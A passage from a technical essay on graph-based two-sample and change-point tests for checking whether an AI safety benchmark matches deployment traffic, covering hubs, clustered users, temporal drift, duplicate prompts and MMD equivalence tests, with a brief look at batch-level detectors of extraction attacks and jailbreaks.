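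The proof covers dimensions up to about 0.45 log N, using natural logarithms, which is about three dimensions for 2,000 prompts and six for a million. A 384-dimensional embedding would need about 10³⁷¹ prompts. Even within the range the proof covers, the limiting values can be rough approximations. In three dimensions with about 1,800 points, Chen's estimate of the response to a change in spread is seven times its limiting value. Chen's simulation with 200 points in 100 dimensions, described earlier, is better evidence for embeddings. In that simulation, one kind of difference showed up in Z_w and the other in Z_d, as the theory predicts.

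### How hubs arise and what they do

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. The squared distance between points x and y, measured from the centre of the data, is

‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

A point unusually close to the centre of the data (small ‖x‖) is closer than usual to all the other points. In two or three dimensions this has a limited effect, because a point at the edge can still have neighbours much closer to it than the central point is. In hundreds of dimensions nearly all distances are similar, so being slightly closer is enough to put the same point on many lists of nearest neighbours.

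In *A new robust graph for graph-based methods*, Zhu and Chen (2023) linked each of 200 points to five neighbours, so a point had ten links on average, counting incoming and outgoing. The five best-connected points averaged 17 links in five dimensions and about 50 in 500 dimensions. Most of that increase had occurred by 50 dimensions.

Hubs make the test depend on a few labels. Zhu and Chen took two samples of 100 points in 1,000 dimensions with slightly different spreads, and gave five points the wrong label. Power fell dramatically when the five were the largest hubs, but only a little when they were chosen at random or were the farthest from the centre. In an evaluation set, a few generic prompts such as "help me with this" might become hubs, and the result could then depend heavily on which source they came from.

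Hubs also raise the variance of the difference between the within-sample counts, which for equal samples is about a quarter of the sum of squared deviations in the number of arrows per point. Five hubs with 50 arrows each, against an average of ten, contribute

5 × 40²/4 = 2,000

If each point's neighbours were random, all 200 points together would contribute about 240. The extra variance makes Z_d less able to detect a difference in spread but barely affects Z_w.

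### Graphs with fewer hubs

Zhu and Chen correct the graph by penalising points with many arrows. Each point ranks the others from nearest to farthest. The ordinary graph chooses k neighbours for every point so that the sum of the ranks is as small as possible. The corrected graph minimises

(sum of the ranks) + λ × (sum of the squared numbers of arrows at each point)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the exact minimum is difficult, so the algorithm starts from the ordinary graph and goes through the points in random order. For each point it looks for k neighbours with a better combination of rank and number of arrows, and it keeps the change if the total falls. The procedure ignores the sample labels, so the permutation test remains valid.

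In five simulated settings with different distributions, power rose quickly as λ increased from 0 to 0.3 and more slowly after that. Zhu and Chen therefore suggest 0.3. Without knowing how the samples differ, an analyst can also plot the variance of the number of arrows against λ and choose the value where the curve flattens. A very large λ would give every point the same number of arrows and discard most of the information about similarity.

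With λ = 0.3 and five neighbours, the five best-connected points in 500 dimensions averaged about 22 arrows instead of 50. By the calculation above, their contribution to the variance falls from 2,000 to about 180. Power improved when the distributions differed in spread, but was about the same as on the ordinary graph when only the means differed.

Another approach is to change the distance, as Sarkar and colleagues did for several graph-based tests. Stolte and colleagues describe one such distance that treats two points as close if their distances to all the other points are similar. In the previous section's example of two shells in 100 dimensions, an outer point is about 0.75 units farther than an inner one from every other point. Apart from random variation, the new distance is therefore near zero within a shell and about 0.75 between shells, so points in the outer shell become neighbours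 of each other.

### Comparisons with other tests

Zhu and Chen compared S on the corrected graph with eight other tests, using 100 points per sample in 50, 500 and 1,000 dimensions. The distributions were normal, skewed or heavy-tailed, and most pairs differed in both mean and spread. The corrected graph gave more power than five spanning trees or √N spanning trees in every setting. In the normal setting, S on the corrected graph had slightly less power than two of the other tests. One was the ball divergence, which compares how much probability the samples give to the same balls. The other was a generalised kernel test, which treats the two within-sample similarities separately, as S does with edges. In the other three settings S performed well, and in two of them it had clearly more power than both of these tests.

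They also compared the first quarter of 2014 with the second, using New York taxi trips to Central Park. They represented each day by the number of trips that started in each cell of a grid. The table gives the share of 1,000 random subsamples in which each test found a difference.

| Test | 30 days per quarter | 50 days per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| S, corrected graph | 0.631 | 0.995 |
| S, ordinary nearest-neighbour graph | 0.573 | 0.982 |
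| Test based on multivariate ranks | 0.319 | 0.681 |
| Generalised kernel test | 0.133 | 0.237 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.057 | 0.110 |
| Ball divergence | 0 | 0 |

Choosing S over maximum mean discrepancy matters far more here than correcting the graph. But this is one dataset, and neighbouring days are not independent, so some of the rejections may be due to that dependence.

Most published comparisons of these tests, including Zhu and Chen's, come from researchers testing their own method. In April 2026, Stolte and colleagues set out to provide a neutral comparison of 36 methods, including the tree, nearest-neighbour and cross-match tests, the later edge-count tests, maximum mean discrepancy, the energy distance and several classifiers. They drew datasets with 2, 10 or 50 variables and a total of 50 to 1,000 observations, split equally or 20 to 80 between the two samples. The distributions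 were normal, log-normal, heavy-tailed or chi-squared, and they differed in mean, spread, correlation or tail shape.

Some of these methods do not define a test, so Stolte and colleagues replaced power with a similar measure. For each method, they simulated pairs of datasets from one distribution and found the value that the method's statistic exceeded in 5% of them. They then recorded how often the statistic exceeded that value for pairs from different distributions, with 500 repetitions per setting. This measure puts all the methods on the same scale, but it uses a known null distribution, which a developer with real prompts would not have.

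Stolte and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to the characteristics of the data, so graph-based tests are not in general better or worse than maximum mean discrepancy, the energy distance or a classifier. For comparing two datasets, they propose combinations of four to six methods. In 90–95% of the settings, at least one method in the combination is almost as good as the best of all 36. A developer who runs five tests and rejects if any p-value is small should lower the level of each to 0.01 to keep the overall level at 0.05, which reduces power somewhat. The settings include at most 50 variables and 1,000 observations, and none of the distributions is divided into separate topics as prompts are.

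### A rare kind of request

For a safety evaluation, the important difference may be a kind of request that the benchmark lacks entirely. Suppose a share 1 − ε of traffic has the same distribution as the benchmark, and the remaining share ε lies in a separate region of embedding space. If f is the benchmark density, the traffic density is (1 − ε)f outside that region. With equal samples, the expected share of between-sample edges approaches

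(1 − ε)/(2 − ε) ≈ 1/2 − ε/4

About Nε/2 of the pooled prompts belong to the new kind. In a tree, each accounts for roughly one edge, which would have had an even chance of running between the samples. The expected loss is therefore about Nε/4 edges, against a standard deviation of about √N/2, or

ε√N/2 standard deviations.

At level 0.05, the test has 50% power when this equals 1.645, which happens at an ε of about 7% with N = 2,000 and about 0.7% with N = 200,000. For 80% power, ε must be about 10.5% and 1.1%, respectively.

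The loss is proportional to ε, so the threshold here is of order N^(−1/2) rather than N^(−1/4). This doesn't contradict Bhattacharya's theorem, which assumes that both distributions cover the same region and change smoothly. If the benchmark already contains the topic, the loss depends on the squared difference again. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of the benchmark and 12% of traffic, with no other differences. The divergence is then about 0.001, and the tree test needs about 2.6 million prompts for 50% power. A developer who could label the topic and compare the two percentages directly would need about 2,650 prompts.

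The new kind of request is also easier to detect if the developer has defined the group in advance. If that group contains five prompts, all from traffic, the p-value is about 1/2⁵, or 0.03. The next table compares several methods by the smallest ε they detect with 50% power at level 0.05.

| Method | 1,000 prompts per source | 100,000 prompts per source |
|---|---|---|
| One spanning tree | 7.1% | 0.73% |
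| Ideal classifier, tested on half the data | 5.2% | 0.52% |
| Five spanning trees | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 groups, corrected for multiple testing | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| One group known in advance | 0.47% | 0.0047% |

The classifier in the second row learns from half the prompts to tell the two sources apart, and the test checks whether its accuracy on the other half is better than chance. Even if it recognises the new kind perfectly, it can only guess on the rest, and those guesses add noise just as the edges among ordinary prompts do. The test in the fourth row divides the pooled prompts into 1,000 groups without using their labels and looks for a group with too many traffic prompts. If one group captures the new kind exactly, as this row assumes, the detectable share is inversely proportional to N, because ordinary prompts add no noise to the comparison.

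The calculation for the tree is optimistic. It assumes that the new requests form one compact cluster. If the 70 requests were unrelated, each would have an ordinary prompt as its nearest neighbour, and almost no between-sample edges would be lost. If they formed clusters of two, about half of the expected loss would remain. The encoder may also fail to separate the new requests, for instance by placing pasted medical records among the benchmark's general medical questions. In high dimensions, a widely scattered group may link mostly to the more compact prompts around it, as the outer shell did.

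Even apart from any new kind of request, traffic never matches a benchmark exactly. A rejection does not show that a new kind of request exists, because it could come from differences in length or style that have no bearing on the model's failures. The standard deviation also assumes that prompts are exchangeable, but fifty near-copies from one user can form a cluster in the traffic sample without representing a larger share of future requests.

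Benchmarks usually have a fixed size, so collecting more traffic alone does not help detect smaller differences. With m benchmark prompts, the signal in the weighted edge-count test is about εm/√N standard deviations, which falls as N rises. With 1,000 benchmark prompts, increasing the traffic sample from 1,000 to 9,000 raises the smallest detectable share from about 7% to about 14%. With a larger traffic sample, more of every prompt's neighbours come from traffic, so a cluster made up only of traffic stands out less. Detecting a share of 0.7% would take 100,000 benchmark prompts.

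These numbers limit what a developer can conclude from a failure to reject. With 1,000 prompts from each source, a new kind of request making up 7% of traffic would go unnoticed half the time. If the model failed on all of those requests, its failure rate in use would be about seven percentage points higher than in the evaluation.

### Tests for diluted attacks

Researchers who monitor traffic for attacks face the same mixture. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to copy a model by querying it repeatedly. It treats a window of traffic as a mixture of ordinary queries, with share 1 − ρ, and attack queries, with share ρ, and tests the whole window instead of each query. The detector learns its rejection threshold by comparing sets of ordinary queries with one another. The paper evaluates it on windows that contain only attack queries and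 on windows that contain both kinds.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares a batch of incoming prompts with an attack-free reference sample, using the model's hidden states instead of a separate encoder's output. The test adapts by finding the features that distinguish the batch from the reference, and it is calibrated to control false alarms. On a dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

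That result fits the calculation above, in which most of the tree test's noise comes from edges between ordinary prompts. A test that concentrates on the features where the samples differ can avoid much of this noise. The features the test found also split the jailbreaks into two groups that lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so even a narrow category of rare prompts may not form the single cluster the calculation assumes.

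## Drift, repeated users and prompts that were never randomly sampled

The permutation test keeps its level only if the prompts are exchangeable, and prompts in deployment traffic often aren't. One person may send ten versions of the same request, and a news story can change what thousands of people ask about for a week. Benchmark prompts also violate the assumption, because someone chose them instead of sampling them at random.

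### Ten prompts from each user

Suppose a developer draws 200 users at random from one population and puts 100 of them in each sample. Each user has sent ten nearly identical prompts, so each sample contains 1,000 prompts. Because both samples come from the same population, a valid test at level 0.05 should reject in at most 5% of such draws.

The minimum spanning tree joins each user's ten prompts with nine edges, all within one sample. These account for 1,800 of the 1,999 edges. The other 199 edges join different users, and about 100 of them run between the samples. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts would give an expected count of 1,000 between-sample edges, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the observed count is about 40 standard deviations too low. In the nearest-neighbour test with up to nine neighbours, every neighbour belongs to the same user, so there are no between-sample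 edges. Collecting more data makes the error worse, and with 400 users the tree count would be about 57 standard deviations too low.

The remedy is to shuffle whole users, keeping each user's ten prompts together and assigning 100 of the 200 users to each sample at random. The 1,800 edges within users then never connect the two samples, and the rest behave like the edges of a tree on 200 points. The count now has a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 7, so the observed value is unremarkable. *Bioconductor Workflow for Microbiome Data Analysis* uses the same approach to compare two litters with the tree test, shuffling the litter labels but keeping all the samples from each animal together.

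The test loses power because it now has 200 independent units instead of 2,000. If a new kind of request comes from a separate group of users, the smallest share that the tree test detects half the time rises from about 7% to about 21%. Adding users would increase power, but adding prompts from the same users would barely help. With very few groups, the test cannot reject at the 5% level. For example, if three templates produced the evaluation set and three users produced the traffic, there would be only 20 possible labellings, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.1.

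Real users also differ in how many prompts they send. Shuffling whole users then changes the number of prompts in each sample, which keeps the test valid but adds noise to the count. Swapping only users who sent the same number of prompts avoids this, but may leave few permutations. Keeping one random prompt per user is simpler, but it gives a person who writes once a month the same weight as a program that sends 100,000 requests a day. The failure rate in deployment is an average over prompts, so the test would check a different distribution.

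Repeated users can also hide a difference. If a developer compares two months of traffic and the same companies send the same templates in both, those prompts link across the months and raise the between-sample count, which makes a change among the other users harder to detect.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians summarise the cost of repeated observations with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

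where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. It is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. If each observation has variance σ², the sum of m of them has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², and dividing by the value for independent observations, mσ², gives the formula.

With ten prompts per user and a within-user correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts estimate an average about as precisely as 526 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the design effect is 10, and the 1,000 prompts estimate the average only as precisely as 100 independent ones.

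Dependence between prompts also affects limits on failure rates. Kaur's 0.57% limit on the harm rate, calculated from 520 harmless outputs, assumes approximately independent trials. If the prompts were 52 groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 5.6%.

Nevalainen, Larocque and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data*, warn that tests that ignore groups do not maintain their nominal significance level. They develop tests for a difference in location and give the most efficient weights for groups of unequal size. Each observation's weight is proportional to one over its group's design effect. With a within-user correlation of ρ = 0.1, a user with ten prompts has a total weight of 5.3 and one with 100 prompts has 9.2. A user's total weight stays below 1/ρ, or 10, however many prompts they send.

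The design effect is only a rough guide for a graph-based test, because it describes the variance of an average. An edge count depends on which pairs of prompts are closest, so grouping changes its mean as well as its variance. In the example with near-identical prompts, multiplying the variance by 10 would raise the standard deviation from 22 to 71, but the observed count would still be almost 13 standard deviations too low.

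The same correlation can also affect the graph very differently depending on the embedding dimension. Suppose embeddings are normal vectors with independent coordinates, 200 users send ten prompts each, and two prompts from one user have a correlation of 0.1 in every coordinate. The design effect is 1.9 in both 50 and 384 dimensions. A prompt's nearest neighbour would come from the same user about 0.5% of the time by chance, but by a rough calculation the actual share would be about 2% in 50 dimensions and about 30% in 384. A test that shuffled single prompts would be only mildly affected in 50 dimensions but would reject almost every time in 384.

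*Graph-theoretic Inference for Random Effects in High-dimensional Studies* (2025) directly tests whether groups matter by keeping the similarity graph fixed and shuffling the group labels, which here would be the users' names. If prompts from the same user are no more alike than prompts from different users, the statistic should look like its shuffled values. But a developer should not shuffle single prompts merely because this test finds no effect, since it may have missed a weak one, and shuffling whole users is valid either way.

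### Dependence over time

Prompts from different users can also depend on each other if they arrive close together, for instance during an exam season or an outage at another provider. When the developer compares one period of traffic with another, prompts sent close together tend to be similar and to fall in the same sample. Shuffling prompts individually breaks this pattern, so the real count looks too low compared with the shuffled counts.

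Chen (2019), in *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency*, proposes circular block permutation, which moves stretches of the sequence instead of single observations. An analyst can use it to compare the first t prompts with the rest.

1. Build the similarity graph on all the prompts and count the edges that run between the two periods.
2. Pick a random starting prompt and move everything before it to the end of the sequence, as if the sequence were a circle.
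3. Cut the new sequence into blocks of L consecutive prompts.
4. Shuffle the blocks, keeping the order within each.
5. Assign the first t positions to the first sample and the rest to the second, and count the between-sample edges on the original graph.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and compare the original count with the results.

With twelve prompts, blocks of three and a start at prompt 5, the blocks are 5-6-7, 8-9-10, 11-12-1 and 2-3-4. One shuffle might put 11-12-1 and 5-6-7 first, and with t = 6 these would form the first sample. The random start gives every prompt the same chance of landing in any position and ensures that no two neighbours are always separated. Two prompts k places apart, with k less than the block length L, fall in different blocks in k of the L possible cuts.

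Chen simulated 10,000 sequences of 200 observations in ten dimensions, with an autocorrelation of only 0.1 and no change in distribution. The test rejected too often when it shuffled single observations, but shuffling blocks of five gave p-values whose distribution was close to the intended one. Using blocks reduced power only slightly. With independent data and a real change in the mean, power was 0.791 when shuffling single observations and 0.779 when shuffling blocks of five. With autocorrelated data and blocks of five, it was 0.775.

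Stronger dependence is much harder to handle. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* simulates sequences of 120 numbers with an autocorrelation of 0.5 and tests for a change in the mean, using blocks without the random start. The test compares averages instead of counting edges, but it involves the same choice.

| Block length | False rejections at level 0.05 | Power |
|---|---|---|
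| 1 | 0.488 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.562 |
| 15 | 0.055 | 0.406 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.220 |

A permutation test that shuffles single observations rejects almost half the time when nothing has changed, so its high power doesn't make it useful. Shuffling blocks of 20 observations brings the false positive rate below 5%, but with only six blocks to rearrange, the test detects fewer than a quarter of real changes.

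Chen suggests increasing L until the test statistic stops changing by more than about 1%. On three simulated sequences with autocorrelations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, this rule chose block lengths of 2, 6 and 8. The rule has no guarantee. *DOMIC* (2026), which looks for changes in how variables depend on each other, proves that block permutation is exact if the blocks are exchangeable and their length is fixed in advance. It also notes that short-range dependence alone does not make neighbouring blocks exchangeable. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) explains that exact validity is possible when observations more than a known distance apart are independent, but that in other cases validity is generally only approximate.

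An evaluation set usually has no order in time, so block permutation does not directly apply when a developer compares it with traffic. A better approach is to draw the traffic sample at random from a long log. If the developer defines the target population as the prompts in that log, the random draws are exchangeable regardless of how users behaved. Few draws will be near-copies from one session unless such copies make up much of the log. Dependence becomes a problem again if the developer wants to generalize to traffic outside the log.

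### Identical prompts

When some prompts are identical, the graph is not unique. Zhang and Chen (2017), in *Graph-based two-sample tests for data with repeated observations*, give an example with only twelve observations and five distinct values that has 2,239,488 equally good graphs.

The choice among equally good graphs can decide the test result. Zhang and Chen used the phone-call data described earlier, where some days have identical networks, and picked four graphs at random from the equally good unions of nine spanning trees. The generalized edge-count test gave p-values of 0.032, 0.141, 0.019 and 0.142, while those from the weighted test ranged from 0.004 to 0.871. An analyst could follow every rule for building the graph and still report either a clear difference or none.

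Zhang and Chen's remedy starts with a graph on the distinct values. They then either average the edge counts over all the graphs consistent with it, or join two observations if any of those graphs joins them. Both versions have simple formulas. If a prompt occurs a times in the evaluation set and b times in traffic, its copies contribute

2ab/(a + b)

between-sample edges to the average and ab to the union. The first formula holds because a tree on a + b copies has a + b − 1 edges, and each is equally likely to join any of the (a + b)(a + b − 1)/2 pairs, of which ab are mixed.

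For a prompt with 40 copies in the evaluation set and 60 in traffic, the average contains 99 edges among the copies, 48 of which connect the two samples. The union contains 4,950 edges, more than twice as many as a spanning tree on 2,000 prompts. A few popular prompts can therefore dominate the union, so averaging is safer for traffic. Zhang and Chen compute the two within-sample counts in the same way and use them to build the generalized and weighted tests.

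Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of graph but does not make the copies independent. If one program sent all 60 copies, the analyst still has to keep them together when shuffling. Deleting duplicates avoids the ties, but the test would then compare only distinct prompts, so a request that users send a million times would count once.

### A match with last month

All of this assumes a single traffic distribution. A window of traffic is a mixture of daily distributions, and a random sample from the window represents their average. Suppose the hospital chain in the earlier example starts using the model on day 21 of a 30-day month. Assuming equal traffic each day, medical records make up 0.1% of prompts before that day and 30% afterwards, or 10% over the month. An evaluation set that matched the month perfectly would give a failure rate of 6.1%, but the rate in the following month would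 be 18.1%.

The total variation bound splits accordingly. If Q is the distribution of evaluation prompts,

|E_next h − E_Q h| ≤ TV(Q, P_last) + TV(P_last, P_next)

where P_last and P_next are the distributions of traffic in the past month and the coming one. Data from the past month can help estimate the first distance. They contain no information about the second without an assumption about how fast traffic changes.

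Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured such changes in web text. They computed the average embedding of each year's documents in three large collections used to train language models. With every encoder they tried, the yearly average moved almost steadily away from the 2013 average, and the change within one collection could be as large as the distance between collections. Part of the change came from how the text was gathered. The sharpest yearly changes in topics came in 2017, when the web archive behind all three collections expanded its coverage. A developer's logs could similarly appear to drift because the developer changed what the system records.

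They also tested whether old evaluations predict new ones. For 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, the error in predicting a model's score grew with the age of the evaluation. Using only the latest score instead of the average of all past scores cut the error by about a third for yearly data and a fifth for monthly data. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve. Scores did not change in a consistent direction, as two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent questions about scientific citations and better on more recent questions about the news. These datasets contain dated documents and questions, not user traffic, where misbehaviour rates can change from week to week. The results still give developers good reason to date any claim that an evaluation set matches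 deployment traffic.

### Finding when traffic changed

A change-point scan looks for the time at which a sequence's distribution changed. *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection* (Chen and Zhang, 2012) builds one graph on all n observations. For each time t, it splits the observations into earlier and later groups and counts the edges between them. It standardises each count, as in the ordinary two-sample test, and takes the largest shortfall as the test statistic. The t where that shortfall occurs is the estimated time of the change. A variant compares the observations inside an interval with all the others, which would suit a surge of requests that lasts a week and then stops.

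Chen and Zhang applied the scan to *Tirant lo Blanc*, a Catalan novel from 1490 that a second author may have finished. They described each of 425 chapters by how often it used words of each length, and found a change around chapter 360, where many scholars had suspected one. They then scanned only the first 350 chapters, which scholars attribute to one author. They found no significant change in word lengths, but they did find one in the frequencies of 25 common words. A scan of traffic can likewise detect a real change in wording that is unrelated to how often the model fails.

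The scan also has the weaknesses of the count it uses. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* includes a simulation in 200 dimensions where the mean and covariance stay the same but the distribution of distances from the centre changes after observation 60. The scan based on between-sample edges detected the change in 499 of 500 sequences, but its median estimate of the change's location was observation 34. A scan with S, the generalized edge-count statistic, on the same graphs detected the change in all 500 and had a median estimate of 61.

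Even a simple shift in the mean can be hard to locate if it is not in the middle of the sequence. Chu and Chen simulated a shift after observation 250. With 500 observations, the original scan detected the shift in 97 of 100 trials and located it to within 20 observations in 89. When they added 250 more observations after the shift, these numbers fell to 83 and 24, because the variance of the between-sample count grows when the samples differ in size. Their scans based on S and on the weighted count avoid much of this loss.

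Gradual drift has no single change-point. In Chen and Zhang's analysis of phone calls, the scan with matched pairs was nearly flat for a long stretch. They suggest this happened because calling patterns changed slowly, so the matching tended to pair each day with the day before or after.

### How repeated testing produces false alarms

A scan tests many splits at once, so a threshold meant for one split is too low for the maximum over all of them. In the simulations of *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, thresholds that gave false alarms about 5% of the time at one fixed split gave them 30–51% of the time when applied to the maximum over 73 splits. The fix is to repeat the whole scan for every shuffle and compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. For 1,000 ten-dimensional observations and one spanning tree, Chen and Zhang's critical value at level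 0.05 is about 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for one split chosen in advance.

A developer who compares an evaluation set with new traffic every month has the same problem. With m independent tests at level 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^m

which is 46% after twelve monthly tests and 93% after a year of weekly ones. These tests are not independent, because they all use the same evaluation set, and an unusual draw of its prompts would affect every comparison. Dividing the level by the number of tests works despite this dependence. Each monthly test would then have to reach a p-value of about 0.004.

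Online monitoring has no final test, so this correction can't be used. *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (Chen, 2016) starts with historical data that contain no change. As each observation arrives, the method rebuilds the nearest-neighbour graph on the L most recent observations, computes a statistic for each possible split among them, and raises an alarm if the largest statistic exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. Shuffling the limited past data is an unreliable way to set the threshold, because those data may not represent future observations, so Chen derives a formula instead.

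In simulations with a run length of 2,000 and L = 200, the detection delay did not depend on when the change occurred. Versions that used all past observations became slower as the history grew. Chu and Chen (2018) developed further nearest-neighbour methods, with formulas for the run length, in *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data*.

A long average run length can still mean frequent false alarms. For a service that receives a million prompts a day, an average run length of 10,000 prompts would produce about 100 false alarms daily. If each observation were an hour of traffic, represented by its average embedding, 10,000 observations would last almost 14 months, but the monitor would miss changes that don't affect the average. The average run length also doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If false alarms come at a constant rate,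 there is a 63% chance of one before the average run length has passed.

Chen's formula assumes independent observations without ties, so repeated users and identical prompts would make alarms more frequent than it predicts. A test on a window of recent prompts can also miss slow drift, because traffic may change little within the window but move far from the evaluation set over a year. The developer also has to compare new traffic with the evaluation set to catch this drift.

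### What a p-value means for a curated benchmark

A p-value is a probability, so a random process must have produced the data. The traffic sample can be drawn at random from a log, but most benchmarks involve no comparable draw. Kaur describes safety benchmarks as curated sets of adversarial prompts, and nobody drew those prompts from a list of possible requests with known probabilities.

Even if Q is defined as the distribution of prompts the benchmark's authors might have written, the prompts are not independent draws from it, because authors fill quotas for each category and remove near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates spreads the prompts out and lowers the number of edges among them. Even if the authors had started from a random sample of traffic, the filtered set would no longer be exchangeable with a fresh sample, and S could reject for that reason alone.

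Alternatively, the analyst could treat the benchmark as a complete population, so that Q gives each of its 520 prompts a probability of 1/520. The analyst then knows before the test that the null hypothesis P = Q is false, because traffic contains prompts that are not in the benchmark. A small p-value would only confirm this, and a large one would mean only that the test lacked power.

If the developer selects the evaluation set at random from a larger pool, the p-value has a clear meaning for that pool. Thomas and colleagues recount an early case from handwriting recognition. In a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, census workers had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out census digits did much worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later created the MNIST dataset by mixing the two sources and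 splitting them into new training and test sets, keeping each writer's digits in only one set. The new sets matched because they came from the same pool, so the match was no evidence about writers outside it.

For an existing benchmark, the between-sample count can still serve as a description. The developer can keep the benchmark fixed, draw many random samples of traffic, and report how the estimated Henze–Penrose divergence varies across them. That range reflects the uncertainty from sampling traffic, and drawing the samples from separate weeks would show how much drift adds. The range includes no uncertainty about the benchmark, because the benchmark's prompts weren't randomly selected.

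## Tests designed to show that two distributions are close

A benchmark can pass a test of equality because the samples are small. With 20 evaluation prompts and 20 from traffic, the tree test at level 0.05 would miss the difference in the hospital example about 70% of the time, although the model fails on 0.16% of test prompts and 18% of real ones. With enough data, a test of equality will reject almost any benchmark, even when the difference is tiny. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of the evaluation distribution and 10.1% of traffic, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance is then 0.001, so a model's failure rates on the two distributions can't differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. With ten million prompts from each source, a comparison of the topic's two shares would still reject equality almost every time.

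Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give both problems as reasons to test a different hypothesis. Tests of equality also give a developer who hopes to report a match an incentive to collect less data.

### Reversing the hypotheses

An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least a margin θ:

H₀: distance(P, Q) ≥ θ

H₁: distance(P, Q) < θ

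Rejecting H₀ is now evidence that the two distributions are close, and the significance level limits the probability of certifying a benchmark that is θ or more away from traffic. Small samples make certification harder instead of easier. Pharmacologists were the first to use such tests, to check whether cheaper new drugs work about as well as established ones.

The simplest version compares two averages. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the example of a new potato variety that should contain about as much of some molecule as an existing one. The analyst runs two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the difference is −Δ or lower, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is Δ or higher. The analyst declares equivalence if both tests reject their hypotheses. Each test can use the full 0.05 level because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

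When comparing whole distributions, the main difficulty is finding the critical value. Shuffling the labels simulates the case P = Q, but the null hypothesis now includes only cases where P and Q differ.

### Liu and Gandy's kernel tests

Liu and Gandy measure distance by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points. Their simulations use one that falls towards zero as the points move apart, at a scale set by the median distance in the data. The squared estimate is

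MMD² = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

They set the critical value in two ways. The first relies on a normal approximation and certifies closeness at level 0.05 when

(MMD² − θ²)/(standard error of MMD²) < −1.645

The normal approximation is good when the distributions are clearly different and the samples are large. As the true distance approaches zero, the distribution of the estimate stops being normal, so the test becomes unreliable for small margins. The standard error can also be too small.

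The second way uses the triangle inequality. If P̂ and Q̂ stand for the two samples,

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q)

The middle term is the observed distance, and the outer terms are sampling noise. If the true distance is θ or more, then θ minus the observed distance cannot exceed the total noise. The analyst therefore concludes that the distributions are close only when this difference is above the 95th percentile of the noise. The analyst estimates that percentile by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling each sample with replacement. Adding the percentile to the observed distance also gives an upper confidence limit on the MMD.

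In simulations with two normal distributions that differed in their means, the normal version certified closeness too often near the margin, while the bootstrap version controlled its error rate. The same happened with images of handwritten digits, where one distribution contained only ones and the other mixed ones and threes. The bootstrap version is cautious because it adds the two noise terms as a worst case, but it still certified nearly every pair of identical distributions. Liu and Gandy repeated each experiment only 100 times, so a true error rate of 5% could easily have appeared as 2% or 8%. Their theory guarantees the right level only as the samples grow, for each fixed pair of distributions. None of the experiments used text.

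For prompts, the harder question is what a small MMD implies about failures. By definition, MMD is the largest difference in averages over all functions whose norm is at most 1, where the norm measures how sharply a function varies relative to the kernel. If the failure probability h depends only on the embedding and has norm B, then

|E_P h − E_Q h| ≤ B × MMD(P, Q)

With 100,000 prompts from each source and similarities of at most 1, the upper limit on MMD would be roughly 0.01 if the two distributions were identical. But nobody knows B for a language model. With a smooth kernel such as the one in the simulations, B is infinite if the failure rate jumps at some boundary, which makes the bound useless.

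### A test that starts from closeness

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) also allow a tolerance in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, first posted in July 2025, but their null hypothesis is that the distance is at most ε. They suggest reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance". That reading has the same flaw as before, because a test with five prompts would almost never reject. Their test can show that a benchmark is more than ε from traffic, which would suit an alarm that ignores harmless shifts, but it cannot show that a benchmark is close.

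Their distance rescales MMD:

MMD²/(4K − a_P − a_Q)

Here K is the largest value of the kernel, a_P is the average similarity of two independent draws from P, and a_Q is the same average for Q. For the same MMD, two concentrated distributions are easier to tell apart than two spread-out ones, and the rescaling gives the concentrated pair a larger distance. The test rejects when the estimate exceeds ε by more than 1.645 standard errors.

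An analyst could use the same theory to certify closeness by reversing the test and requiring the estimate to be at least 1.645 standard errors below ε, although Liu and Gandy's results suggest that this would be unreliable for small ε. Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no normal approximation. With m points per sample, the probability that the estimate differs from the true distance by more than t is at most 4exp(−mt²/9). For 100,000 prompts from each source, the true distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is within 0.02 of the estimate with 95% confidence. As with MMD, the developer would still have to connect that distance to failure rates.

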